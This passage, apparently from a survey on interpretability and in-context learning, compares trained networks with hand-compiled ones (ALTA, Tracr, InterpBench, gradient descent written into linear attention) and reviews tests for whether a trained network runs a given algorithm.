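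Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, examined parity more closely. Their language, also called ALTA, compiles to transformers that use the same weights in every layer, so it can express loops. They wrote the bit-flipping algorithm as a program that processes one more position in each layer, and the counting algorithm as a program that needs only one layer. The compiled networks gave the correct answer for every test string. They then trained transformers on strings of up to 20 digits, using only inputs and answers, and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The trained networks handled some longer strings correctly, but not those with more ones than any training string.

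A network that counted the 1s would fail in this way, because it has to learn separately whether each total is odd or even, but a network that flipped a bit at each 1 would not. The errors therefore rule out the bit-flipping algorithm. Correct answers alone could not have shown which algorithm the network used. The errors are consistent with counting but don't prove it, since Shaw and colleagues inferred the algorithm from the network's behaviour.

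The transformers could have learned bit-flipping with more help. Shaw and colleagues trained the feed-forward weights on the program's intermediate values and compiled all the other weights. The network worked at every length they tested when the program located neighbouring digits by relative position. A version that used absolute positions failed on longer strings because it had not been trained on positions beyond 20.

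Bit-flipping is also the simpler program by one measure. After Shaw and colleagues removed everything that the training strings did not require, it had 7 rules and counting had 31. Ordinary training still produced behaviour that matched counting, which uses fewer layers. This complicates the argument that training favours compact, general methods such as search, because which method is most compact depends on the measure.

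Training can fail to produce an algorithm partly because of the data. If one of the algorithm's rules makes no difference on the training inputs, nothing in training pushes the network to learn that rule, even when training uses every intermediate value. Shaw and colleagues prove that the compiled feed-forward weights are then not a strict local optimum of a training loss that also penalises large weights. The weights are a strict local optimum if every rule makes a difference, at least when only one weight changes at a time, but training may still arrive at different weights.

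The same gap appeared on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled ALTA program was right on every example, but it needed up to 512 layers. Transformers trained in the usual way did poorly on the difficult test sets, and adding layers, up to 256 in the encoder and 256 in the decoder, did not help.

Graph search is closer to what a mesa-optimiser might do. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) trained graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector using information from its neighbours. They trained the networks on breadth-first search, depth-first search (which follows one path as far as it can before backtracking) and Bellman-Ford, a shortest-path algorithm. Accuracy was about 99% for all three algorithms on graphs of the sizes used in training. On larger graphs, it averaged 95% for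 breadth-first search, 87% for Bellman-Ford and 12% for depth-first search.

Training examples for depth-first search are normally longer and more complicated, so Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether this explained the difference. Breadth-first accuracy was still 93% when they lengthened the examples to process one neighbour at a time, while depth-first accuracy was 12% even with simplified examples. They suggest that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms whose steps can run in parallel. If this is true in general, training is more likely to produce a search that expands many positions at once than one that explores a single line and backtracks.

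Even the accurate networks worked differently inside from compiled ones. Their attention slightly resembled the compiled pattern in the first steps and then diverged, and accuracy was not strongly related to how closely a network's internals matched the algorithm. A network can encode the same algorithm in another form, so a mismatch with one construction does not prove that the network failed to learn it. When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained compiled networks further, some drifted away from the correct solution, depending on the order of the data.

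Writing the Bellman-Ford network by hand also suggested which parts of the trained networks to examine. The standard architecture uses edge lengths to compute attention weights and final answers, but it has no natural place to add up distances along a path, so Saldyt and Kambhampati had to extend it for the hand-built network. Trained networks without the extension still learned the task well, so they may pass the lengths on through their attention weights or leave the adding to the layers that produce the answer.

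### Test cases with a known answer

An explanation of a trained network is hard to check because nobody knows the right one. For a compiled network, the right explanation is the program it was compiled from. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to recover that program automatically. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them into transformers with Tracr, and trained another transformer to write out each program from the compiled weights.

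They tested this decompiler on 1,000 new programs. When it wrote each program unaided, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs computed the same function as the original. When it received the correct beginning of the program at every step, exact matches rose to about 30%, but the share that computed the same function fell to 41%, possibly because the decompiler could no longer build on its own earlier choices. The paper's headline figures of more than 30% and more than 70% therefore come from different settings.

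The gap between 26% and 73% arises because different programs can compute the same function. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60% matched the outputs of at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% were exact duplicates. Some differences are trivial, such as two ways of writing a step that agree for all non-negative numbers.

These results show that compiled weights are fairly easy to read, at least for a decompiler about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. Thurnherr and Riesen warn that trained weights are dense and have no obvious structure, whereas compiled weights are mostly zeros. The main objection to using compiled networks as test cases is that a tool could succeed by exploiting their sparse, obvious structure. Lindner and colleagues accept that passing such a test is only a minimum requirement.

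They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For a sorting program, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, while the compiled network had used a separate dimension for every possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

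In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) answered the objection by training ordinary-looking networks to contain a known circuit, meaning a set of components that carry out a specified computation. They started from an existing method, *interchange intervention training*. In the program for the fraction of x's, for example, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 on the input x, a, c, x and 0, 0, 0, 1 on a, a, c, x. Replacing the marks in the first run with those from the second changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The method assigns a component of a new transformer to the marks and trains the transformer so that swapping that component's activations has the same effect.

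After this training, components without an assigned role can still contribute to the answer. To counter this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the output. Components outside the circuit had little effect on the output when the penalty was used, but often affected it considerably otherwise.

InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found by hand in the language model GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the Tracr-based networks and the GPT-2 one. In the network that computes the fraction of x's, the weights they examined were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than those of the compiled one. They also measured how much accuracy the networks lost after removing the components that a circuit-finding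 method had rejected. Across 11 tasks, the InterpBench networks' losses were closer to those of ordinarily trained networks than the compiled networks' losses were.

They then compared five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the other four, including subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version of it was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

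The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They noticed very small gradients, which could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The gradients may be small because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until the networks scored 100% on both kinds of swap. The circuits may also be imperfect descriptions of the networks. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuits affected the output, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

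The networks in InterpBench are small, and each runs a single algorithm that people chose for it, unlike a language model, which runs many algorithms at once that nobody chose. Gupta and colleagues expect a tool that fails on their networks to fail on large models too, but one that works on them may still fail on a large model.

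## A gradient descent step written into attention weights

A linear self-attention layer can carry out a gradient descent step because both multiply vectors and add up the results. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote weight matrices that make the layer compute exactly how the step would change the model's predictions.

### The matrices

Each example in the prompt is one token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, which holds the $d$ entries of the input followed by the target. A last token holds the test input, whose target the network has to predict. (Many papers call it the query, but in attention every token has a query vector, so "test token" is clearer.) Let $w_0$ be the weight vector of the linear model before the step. The matrices are

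$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ w_0^{\top} & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I.$$

The key of token $i$ is then $(x_i, 0)$ and the query of token $j$ is $(x_j, 0)$, so keys and queries read the inputs and ignore the targets. The value of token $i$ is $(0,\; w_0\cdot x_i - y_i)$, the current error on that example. The projection $P$ carries the learning rate divided by the number of examples. With these vectors, the attention update leaves every input as it was and changes only the last entry of each token:

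$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_0\cdot x_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j).$$

A gradient step changes the weights by an amount $\Delta w$, and therefore changes the prediction for the input $x_j$ by

$$\Delta w\cdot x_j = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_0\cdot x_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j).$$

The two sums agree term by term, apart from the sign. The value supplies the error, the key supplies $x_i$, the query supplies $x_j$, and the projection supplies $\eta/N$. So the layer's update is $y_j \leftarrow y_j - \Delta w\cdot x_j$. If the last entry of the test token starts at $-w_0\cdot x_{\text{test}}$, it ends at $-(w_0+\Delta w)\cdot x_{\text{test}}$, which is minus the new prediction. The network's output matrix can flip the sign.

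### Why the data change and the weights do not

An ordinary gradient step would replace $w_0$ by $w_0 + \Delta w$. An attention layer cannot do this, because its matrices stay fixed during the forward pass and it can write only to the tokens. The construction subtracts the change from the targets instead, which leaves the same errors:

$$(w_0+\Delta w)\cdot x_i - y_i \;=\; w_0\cdot x_i - (y_i - \Delta w\cdot x_i).$$

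Updating the model by a gradient step leaves the same errors as keeping the model fixed and shifting the targets by the corresponding amount. The next step depends only on the inputs and these errors, so a second layer with the same matrices computes it, and $K$ layers compute $K$ steps.

The tokens represent the weight vector only through its effects on the examples and the test input, not as a list of numbers. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses the same algebra in the other direction. It shows that the predictions of a layer trained by gradient descent equal attention over its training examples, each stored as an input and an error signal, so a researcher can see how much each example contributed to a prediction.

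### Three examples and two layers

The training examples are $x = (1,0)$ with $y = 2$, $x = (0,1)$ with $y = -1$, and $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 1$. The test input is $(2,1)$, the starting weights are zero and the learning rate is 1. The weight vector $(2,-1)$ fits all three examples, so the true answer for the test input is 3.

In the first layer, the dot products of the test input with the three inputs are 2, 1 and 3. The values are minus the targets: $-2$, $1$ and $-1$. The layer adds

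$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(-2)(2) + (1)(1) + (-1)(3)\big] = -2$$

to the test token's last entry, so the prediction is 2. Gradient descent gives the same result, since its first step leads to $w = \tfrac13\big[2(1,0) - (0,1) + (1,1)\big] = (1,0)$. The layer also updates the examples, whose last entries become the remaining errors 1, $-1$ and 0 (target minus prediction). The second layer uses these to add $\tfrac13\big[(-1)(2) + (1)(1) + 0\big] = -\tfrac13$ to the test token, which brings the prediction to 7/3.

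| Token | Input | Last entry at the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Example 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Example 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test token | (2, 1) | 0 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Implied $w$ | | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (4/3, −1/3) |

Each further layer removes a third of the remaining gap, so the prediction needs 13 layers to come within 0.01 of 3. Progress is slow because the first step corrects $w$ completely in the direction $(1,1)$ but only partly in the direction $(1,-1)$, where the loss is shallower. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allow a matrix $A$ between keys and queries, so that the dot product $x_i\cdot x_j$ becomes $x_i^{\top}A\,x_j$ and the layer takes a preconditioned step. With

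$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

a single layer would answer 3. But $A$ is part of the network's weights, which are the same for every prompt, and this $A$ is right only for inputs like these three.

### Keeping the test token out

The sums in the construction run over the examples only, whereas ordinary attention would include the test token among the keys and values. Including it would not change the first layer's result in the worked example, because the test token's last entry is 0 and so is its value. After the first layer the entry is $-2$. If the second layer included the test token, the token would act as a fourth example with input $(2,1)$ and target 0, on which the current model is wrong by 2. The dot product of $(2,1)$ with itself is 5, so the update would gain an extra term of $\tfrac13\cdot 2\cdot 5 = \tfrac{10}{3}$. The entry would become $-2-\tfrac13+\tfrac{10}{3}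 = 1$, and the network would predict $-1$ instead of $7/3$.

Von Oswald and colleagues note that one can drop the exclusion if the starting weights are close to zero. This holds for a single layer, but the example shows that it fails from the second layer on. Ahn and colleagues therefore mask the last token out of the keys and values in every layer. They prove that $L$ masked layers compute exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent starting from zero.

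### What the construction assumes

Another reason the starting model has to be near zero is that the test token's last entry must begin as $-w_0\cdot x_{\text{test}}$. The prompt can contain a 0 there if $w_0 = 0$, but any other $w_0$ would require computing that number before the first layer.

The number of examples is also built in, because the projection contains $1/N$. If the prompt listed each of the three examples twice, the matrices above would produce steps twice as long. The estimate of $w$ would then swing back and forth along $(1,1)$ and never converge.

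A larger departure from ordinary transformers is that the attention layer has no softmax. Softmax would make the output a weighted average of the values. In the example, it would turn the scores 2, 1 and 3 into weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and the weighted average of the targets would be about 1.06 instead of 2. No weighted average of the targets 2, $-1$ and 1 can reach the true answer, 3, unless the projection scales it up.

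Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using two heads to correct this. When the scores are small, each softmax weight is roughly a constant plus a term proportional to the dot product minus the average dot product. The average appears because the softmax divides by a total that depends on the scores. A second head with opposite scores has the same constant, so subtracting its output cancels the constant and leaves the second term. The average is close to zero if the inputs are spread evenly around zero. In the example it is 2, and the two heads would predict 2/3 where the gradient step predicts 2.

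Long prompts reduce the difference between softmax and linear attention. In experiments with Gaussian inputs, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) found that as the prompt grows, the outputs of softmax attention approach those of linear attention with its sum divided by the prompt length. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that the two give identical predictions for an infinitely long context, in its Gaussian setting and without constant terms in the values. They agree because exponential weights shift the mean of a Gaussian by an amount linear in the query, and plain dot products have the same effect. Neither result shows that softmax attention can stand in for linear attention in a prompt with three examples.

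The softmax can also be part of the algorithm. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) set weights by hand for classification. They assume that all inputs have length one. The exponential of a dot product then equals, up to a constant factor, the RBF kernel, a standard measure of similarity that falls off with the distance between two inputs. A softmax layer takes one gradient step for a model that is linear in the features behind this kernel, with a learning rate that shrinks when many examples lie near the test input. This is gradient descent in a looser sense, because two test inputs with the same examples get different learning rates, so no single updated model gives both predictions. The construction still starts from zero and needs each example's input and label in one token.

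### Joining separate tokens

Prompts usually list inputs and targets as separate tokens, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, as Garg and colleagues do in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Attention cannot compute a gradient step directly from this format, because the step needs the product of an input and its error, and a single token's key and value have to supply both. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore give weights for an extra layer that first joins each input and its target into one token.

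The layer depends on positional encodings, vectors that mark where each token stands. Let token $j$ carry a vector $p_j$ with a single 1 in place $j$. The key matrix reads out a token's own position, and the query matrix reads it out shifted by one place. The dot product of key $i$ and query $j$ is then 1 if token $i$ comes directly after token $j$, and 0 otherwise, so each token receives the value of its right-hand neighbour alone. For an input token, that value is the neighbour's target minus $p_j$. Adding it to the part of the token that held $p_j$ cancels the position and leaves the target in its place:

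$$(x,\; p_j) \;\rightarrow\; (x,\; p_j + y - p_j) = (x,\; y).$$

The same copying step leaves the target tokens holding a target and the next example's input. A second head can remove these mismatched pairs by subtracting each such token from itself. One gradient step on an ordinary prompt therefore takes two layers, since the copying needs a layer in addition to the one that performs the update.

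Copying from the right does not work in a language model, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The target would have to copy the input from its left instead, which is how Akyürek and colleagues begin their own construction.

### A longer construction for the same step

Akyürek and colleagues built gradient descent from general operations that move numbers between tokens, multiply them, or add scaled copies of them. Each operation takes one full transformer layer with attention and a multilayer perceptron, and a gradient step on a single example takes nine:

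1. Copy $x_1$ into the token that holds $y_1$.
2. Compute $w\cdot x_1$.
3. Subtract $y_1$ to get the error.
4. Multiply the error by $x_1$.
5. Write the current $w$ into the token.
6. Add the contribution of the ridge penalty to the gradient.
7. Subtract the scaled gradient from $w$ to get the new weights $w'$.
8. Copy $w'$ into the token that holds the next input.
9. Multiply $w'$ by that input to get the prediction.

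The perceptrons are needed because the design has to multiply two numbers that sit in the same token, and a perceptron only adds its inputs and applies a fixed curve. Akyürek and colleagues use a common curve called GELU, which is nearly a parabola close to zero. This gives

$$ab \approx \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\big[\mathrm{GELU}(a+b)-\mathrm{GELU}(a)-\mathrm{GELU}(b)\big]$$

for small $a$ and $b$. For 0.1 and 0.2 the right-hand side is about 0.0195, close to the true product of 0.02. Linear attention needs no such approximation, because it already multiplies a value, a key and a query, and the effect of a gradient step on a prediction is a sum of exactly such triple products.

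The longer construction handles one example at a time, so the number of layers needed for a pass through all the examples grows with the number of examples, up to 27 for the three above. But it works with softmax attention and separate tokens. It also writes $w$ out in full, whereas the shorter construction never stores it. Searching a trained network's activations for a weight vector is therefore a search for the longer design, and finding none would not be evidence against the shorter one.

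Akyürek and colleagues also built a step of exact ridge regression, using the same kinds of operation plus a division. The step updates an inverse matrix for one example and requires tokens whose length grows with $d^2$ instead of $d$. Transformers can therefore express at least two different solvers for regression.

### Fast weights

The short construction builds on an idea from 1991, when Schmidhuber proposed networks in which a slow network, trained by gradient descent, writes the "fast" weights of a second network as the input arrives. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out that linear attention works this way, because each token adds a term $v_i k_i^{\top}$ to the running sum $W$ that the layer applies to its query. With the worked example's targets as values and its inputs as keys, the running sum goes from $(2,0)$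 to $(2,-1)$ to $(3,0)$. Dividing the final sum by 3 gives $(1,0)$, the result of the first gradient step.

A sum of this kind is a memory that can return the value stored with a key. According to Schlag and colleagues, it does so without interference from other stored values only if the keys are perpendicular, and a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions. With the first two examples alone, one step with a learning rate of 2 would give the correct weights $(2,-1)$. The third input is not perpendicular to either of the first two, so it distorts what the memory returns. The later layers of the construction remove this distortion.

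Schlag and colleagues dealt with it inside the layer. Before storing a new pair, their version looks up what the memory already returns for the key and writes only a correction:

$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}.$$

This update is the *delta rule*, and it equals a gradient step on the squared error of one example with learning rate $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the first example moves the weights to $(2,0)$, the second moves them to $(2,-1)$, and the third leaves them unchanged, so one layer outputs 3. The delta rule corrects errors from one token to the next, but it needs a new kind of layer. Von Oswald and colleagues kept the plain sum, which corrects errors only from one layer to the next.

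### The four parts of an optimiser

The stacked construction has all four parts of an optimiser. The running solution is the set of last entries, which encode $w$ through the remaining errors and the prediction. The score is the squared error, which enters only through the errors that the attention values carry. The rule is the attention update, and the output is the test token's last entry, which depends on the errors remaining after earlier layers. People chose the objective here, so it would be a mesa-objective only if training produced the same weights.

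This holds for two or more layers. A single layer, which takes one step from zero, is a borderline case. It computes $\tfrac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{test}})$, a sum of the targets that gives more weight to inputs similar to the test input. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. Garg and colleagues used the same formula with $\eta = 1$ as one of their baselines and described it as averaging the products $y_i x_i$, without mentioning gradient descent.

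Storing the solution in the data makes the network vulnerable to some changes made partway through the computation. If a researcher changes the test token's entry from $-2$ to $-10$ after the first layer, the later layers add the same corrections as before, and the prediction approaches 11 instead of 3. If the researcher instead raises the first example's entry from 1 to 4, the later layers respond as they would to a target of 5 in the prompt, and the prediction approaches 6. Gradient descent recovers from a changed $w$, but this network does so only if the researcher changes the last entries of all four tokens together, by the amounts that a different $w$ would have produced.

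## How to test whether a trained network matches a hand-built one

A researcher can use a hand-built network to predict four things to check in a trained one: its output for any prompt, the contents of its tokens after each layer, its response when someone changes those contents, and its weights. Matching outputs are the easiest to find but the weakest evidence that the trained network runs the same algorithm. Matching weights would be the strongest evidence, because the hand-built network provably runs the algorithm on every input. When the networks differ, a difference in outputs is the most informative because it shows that they compute different functions, while a difference in weights is the least informative because networks with different weights can compute the same function.

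### Outputs on familiar inputs

The simplest test gives the network and the reference algorithm the same new prompts, of the kind that the network met in training. Let $\hat y_\theta(x_\tau)$ be the network's prediction for the test input of prompt $\tau$, and $\hat y_{\text{ref}}(x_\tau)$ the algorithm's. Over $T$ prompts, the average *prediction distance* is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\big|\hat y_\theta(x_\tau)-\hat y_{\text{ref}}(x_\tau)\big|.$$

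Von Oswald and colleagues averaged over 10,000 prompts. They also compared how each prediction reacts to small changes in the test input. This *sensitivity* is the gradient $g = \partial \hat y/\partial x_\tau$, and for a linear model $\hat y = w\cdot x$ it is simply $w$. The average cosine similarity of the two sensitivities is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{g_\theta\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_\theta\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert},$$

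which is 1 if they always point in the same direction. A third measure is the length of their difference, $\lVert g_\theta-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert$.

The worked example from the construction, with inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, targets 2, $-1$ and 1, and test input $(2,1)$, shows why one output is not enough. One gradient step with learning rate 1 predicts 2, while ridge regression with penalty 1 gives

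$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 3\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.125\\ -0.375\end{pmatrix}$$

and predicts 1.875. A network that answers 1.95 is within 5% of both.

| Algorithm | $w$ | Prediction for (2, 1) | Prediction for (3, 1) | Prediction for (2, 1) after doubling all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Ridge regression | (1.125, −0.375) | 1.875 | 3 | 2.58 |
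| Least squares | (2, −1) | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The gradient step and ridge regression make the same prediction for the test input $(3,1)$, although they have fitted different models. Comparing their sensitivities compares the whole models. The two sensitivities have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and their difference has length 0.40. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can also miss differences between models. For example, gradient steps with learning rates of 0.5 and 1 have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but the first step's prediction is half the second's.

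*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* uses two related measures. The first is the cosine similarity between the network's errors on each target in a prompt and the algorithm's errors on the same targets. Any noise in the targets enters both sets of errors and makes any two sensible algorithms look alike. The second measure fits a $w$ to the network's predictions for many test inputs that follow the same examples. The fit returns a $w$ even if the predictions are not linear in the test input, so a researcher also has to check how well the fitted model reproduces them.

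Close agreement on all these measures rules out algorithms that behave differently on ordinary prompts. But good solvers tend to agree on those prompts anyway, because they all approximate the same right answers.

### Outputs on unfamiliar inputs

To separate the remaining candidates, researchers look for prompts on which the candidates' predictions differ. In the example, they can double all the inputs and targets in the context, but not the test input. The gradient step multiplies each input by its target, so its prediction rises fourfold, from 2 to 8. Least squares stays at 3, because the same $w$ still fits. The ridge penalty matters less when the data values are larger, so ridge regression moves towards least squares and predicts about 2.58.

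Some changes of this kind don't show which of the three algorithms a network uses. For example, if a researcher doubles only the targets, all three predictions double, because all three algorithms are linear in the targets.

Von Oswald and colleagues changed the range of the inputs and, separately, the size of the true weights. Changing the weight size only rescales the targets, so it cannot distinguish these three solvers. They also tested the network on inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which were not used in training, and applied a single trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. A layer that has learned a general update rule should keep reducing the error if the steps are short enough, whereas a shortcut learned for a single application might not.

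Two details of such comparisons can make agreement look stronger than it is. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly compared losses in these tests, but different predictions can have the same loss. If the right answer is 3, for example, predictions of 2 and 4 have the same squared error. For networks of more than two layers, they also clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 after every step, in both the trained network and the reference algorithm. Clipping kept training stable, but it also limits how far either loss can rise, which partly explains the similar plateaus on extreme inputs.

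A mismatch on unfamiliar inputs is harder to interpret because the network may be running a different algorithm, or the reference algorithm with components that are accurate only over its training range. The GELU trick for multiplying two numbers, for example, works only when both are small.

### Intermediate states

An iterative algorithm produces a series of estimates, and a network that runs it should produce the same series across its layers. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* trains a separate linear readout for each layer to get predictions from the middle layers too. It then compares each layer's predictions with those the algorithm makes after different numbers of steps.

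The main rival to gradient descent in that paper is a form of Newton's method. It keeps an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^{\top}X$, improves it by

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM,$$

and predicts with $w = MX^{\top}y$. The paper starts from a multiple of $S$, but a start at $M = I/3$ makes the comparison with gradient descent especially clear. For the worked example, the predictions are:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
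|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3.00 |

Gradient descent also produces every one of these Newton estimates, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a network whose layers each resemble some gradient step is only weak evidence for gradient descent. The spacing between those steps is more informative, because successive layers of the construction are one gradient step apart, while a network running this version of Newton's method would double the equivalent number of steps at each layer.

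The comparison rules out a network that computes its answer in one layer and then carries it forward. Its weak point is the readout, which is trained and may extract information that later layers ignore. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that *probes*, small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, can likewise succeed on a representation that plays no causal role in the network's behaviour.

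### Causal interventions

Researchers can find out whether a network uses a representation by changing it. In an *interchange intervention*, they copy part of a trained network's internal state from its run on one prompt into its run on another. They then make the corresponding swap in the hand-built algorithm and compare the network's output with the algorithm's. InterpBench used this kind of swap during training.

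Prompt A is the worked example, and prompt B has the same inputs with the targets 0, 1 and 1. The correct answers for the test input $(2,1)$ are 3 for A and 1 for B. After the first layer of the construction, the prediction is 2 for A and 4/3 for B. At this point, the test copies the last entries of B's three examples into the run on A and leaves the test token unchanged. These entries hold B's remaining errors, which would have lowered B's prediction by 1/3, to 1. They lower A's prediction by the same amount, so with many more layers it approaches $2 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac53$. A network that reached its answers in another way would probably not produce 5/3.

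Copying the test token's entry as well would make the rest of the run identical to a run on B, because the two prompts have the same inputs. The network would then output 1, the answer for B, whatever algorithm its later layers use, so the result wouldn't show which algorithm that is.

These tests are based on *causal abstraction*. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which examines whether causal abstraction is enough for understanding networks, defines an abstraction map as a translation from the network's hidden states into the algorithm's variables. Under that map, interventions on the network must correspond to interventions on the algorithm. A simple score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Real-valued predictions count as the same if they agree within some tolerance.

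A small example in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows how this score differs from ordinary accuracy. The network takes two true-or-false inputs and is right on all four combinations. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each allows 16 swaps between pairs of inputs, for 32 in total. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on six of these swaps, so the score is 81.25%. Further training on swaps raised it to 100% without changing any of the four answers.

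A variable in the algorithm may be spread across several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) handles this by rotating the activations before swapping them along the new directions. Researchers must train the rotation, which gives them more freedom to make a hypothesis fit. A successful swap is weaker evidence when the map from activations to variables is more flexible, because a flexible enough map could do part of the computation itself.

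Researchers also choose which swaps to try, because the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025). A score of 95% is weak evidence of a match if 95% of the swaps would leave the output unchanged under every hypothesis.

### Weights

Comparing weights directly usually fails because many sets of weights compute the same function. In an attention layer, a researcher can double the key matrix and halve the query matrix without changing any dot products. Flipping the signs of both matrices also leaves the dot products unchanged, but averaging each matrix with its flipped version gives zero. A researcher can also reorder the neurons in a feed-forward block, provided that their incoming and outgoing weights move with them.

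Transformers have several such symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list them by component:

- Neurons in a feed-forward block with GELU can change order. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, one neuron can also be split into several that share its work.
- Attention heads can change order, and one head can likewise be split into several.
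- The residual stream can be rotated or reflected if all the layers that read from it and write to it change accordingly. This applies directly to one common way of normalising vectors and, after some rewriting, to another.
- Inside an attention head, any invertible matrix can be inserted between queries and keys, or between values and outputs, and cancelled again.

Researchers can remove the last symmetry by comparing products instead of separate matrices, because only the combined key-query matrix and the combined value-output matrix affect what a head does. In linear attention, multiplying one product by any nonzero number and dividing the other by it still leaves the head's output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues fixed this scale by dividing the key-query product by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying the other product by the same number. They could then compare the matrices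 with the construction by eye.

They also averaged the corrected weights with the constructed ones and measured the loss of the resulting network. Theus and colleagues use a more thorough version of this test, which checks every mixture of two networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The *loss barrier* is

$$B = \max_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\lambda L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

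The loss barrier between two networks is close to zero if mixing their weights does no harm. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that mixing typically fails for raw weights but often works once researchers account for symmetries.

A high barrier may only mean that the alignment has not accounted for some symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) aligned networks by reordering their neurons and concluded that reordering is necessary but not sufficient. When each layer of their deeper networks had its own weights, von Oswald and colleagues could mix the networks with the reference algorithm for only some training seeds, because rescaling one layer affects the others. A low barrier can also mislead, because some methods train the alignment itself to reduce the mixture's loss, and some allow changes that only approximately preserve the network's function. If both networks were trained,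 a low barrier suggests that they are alike but doesn't identify the algorithm in either.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that all do modular addition with perfect accuracy seem to use different algorithms. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. In many of the networks, the learned vectors for the numbers lay on circles.

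Earlier research had found an algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, that adds the two angles. It has to multiply coordinates of the two vectors. Zhong and colleagues also found a second algorithm, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint of the two vectors. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 8 + 8 all give 4, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore find the sum from the pair of opposite "pizza slices" that contains the midpoint. This fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle.

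The two algorithms give each possible answer $c$ a different score. For inputs $a$ and $b$ on one circle,

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \big|\cos\big(\omega(a-b)/2\big)\big|\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $\omega$ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. In the Pizza, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. In the Clock, it does not.

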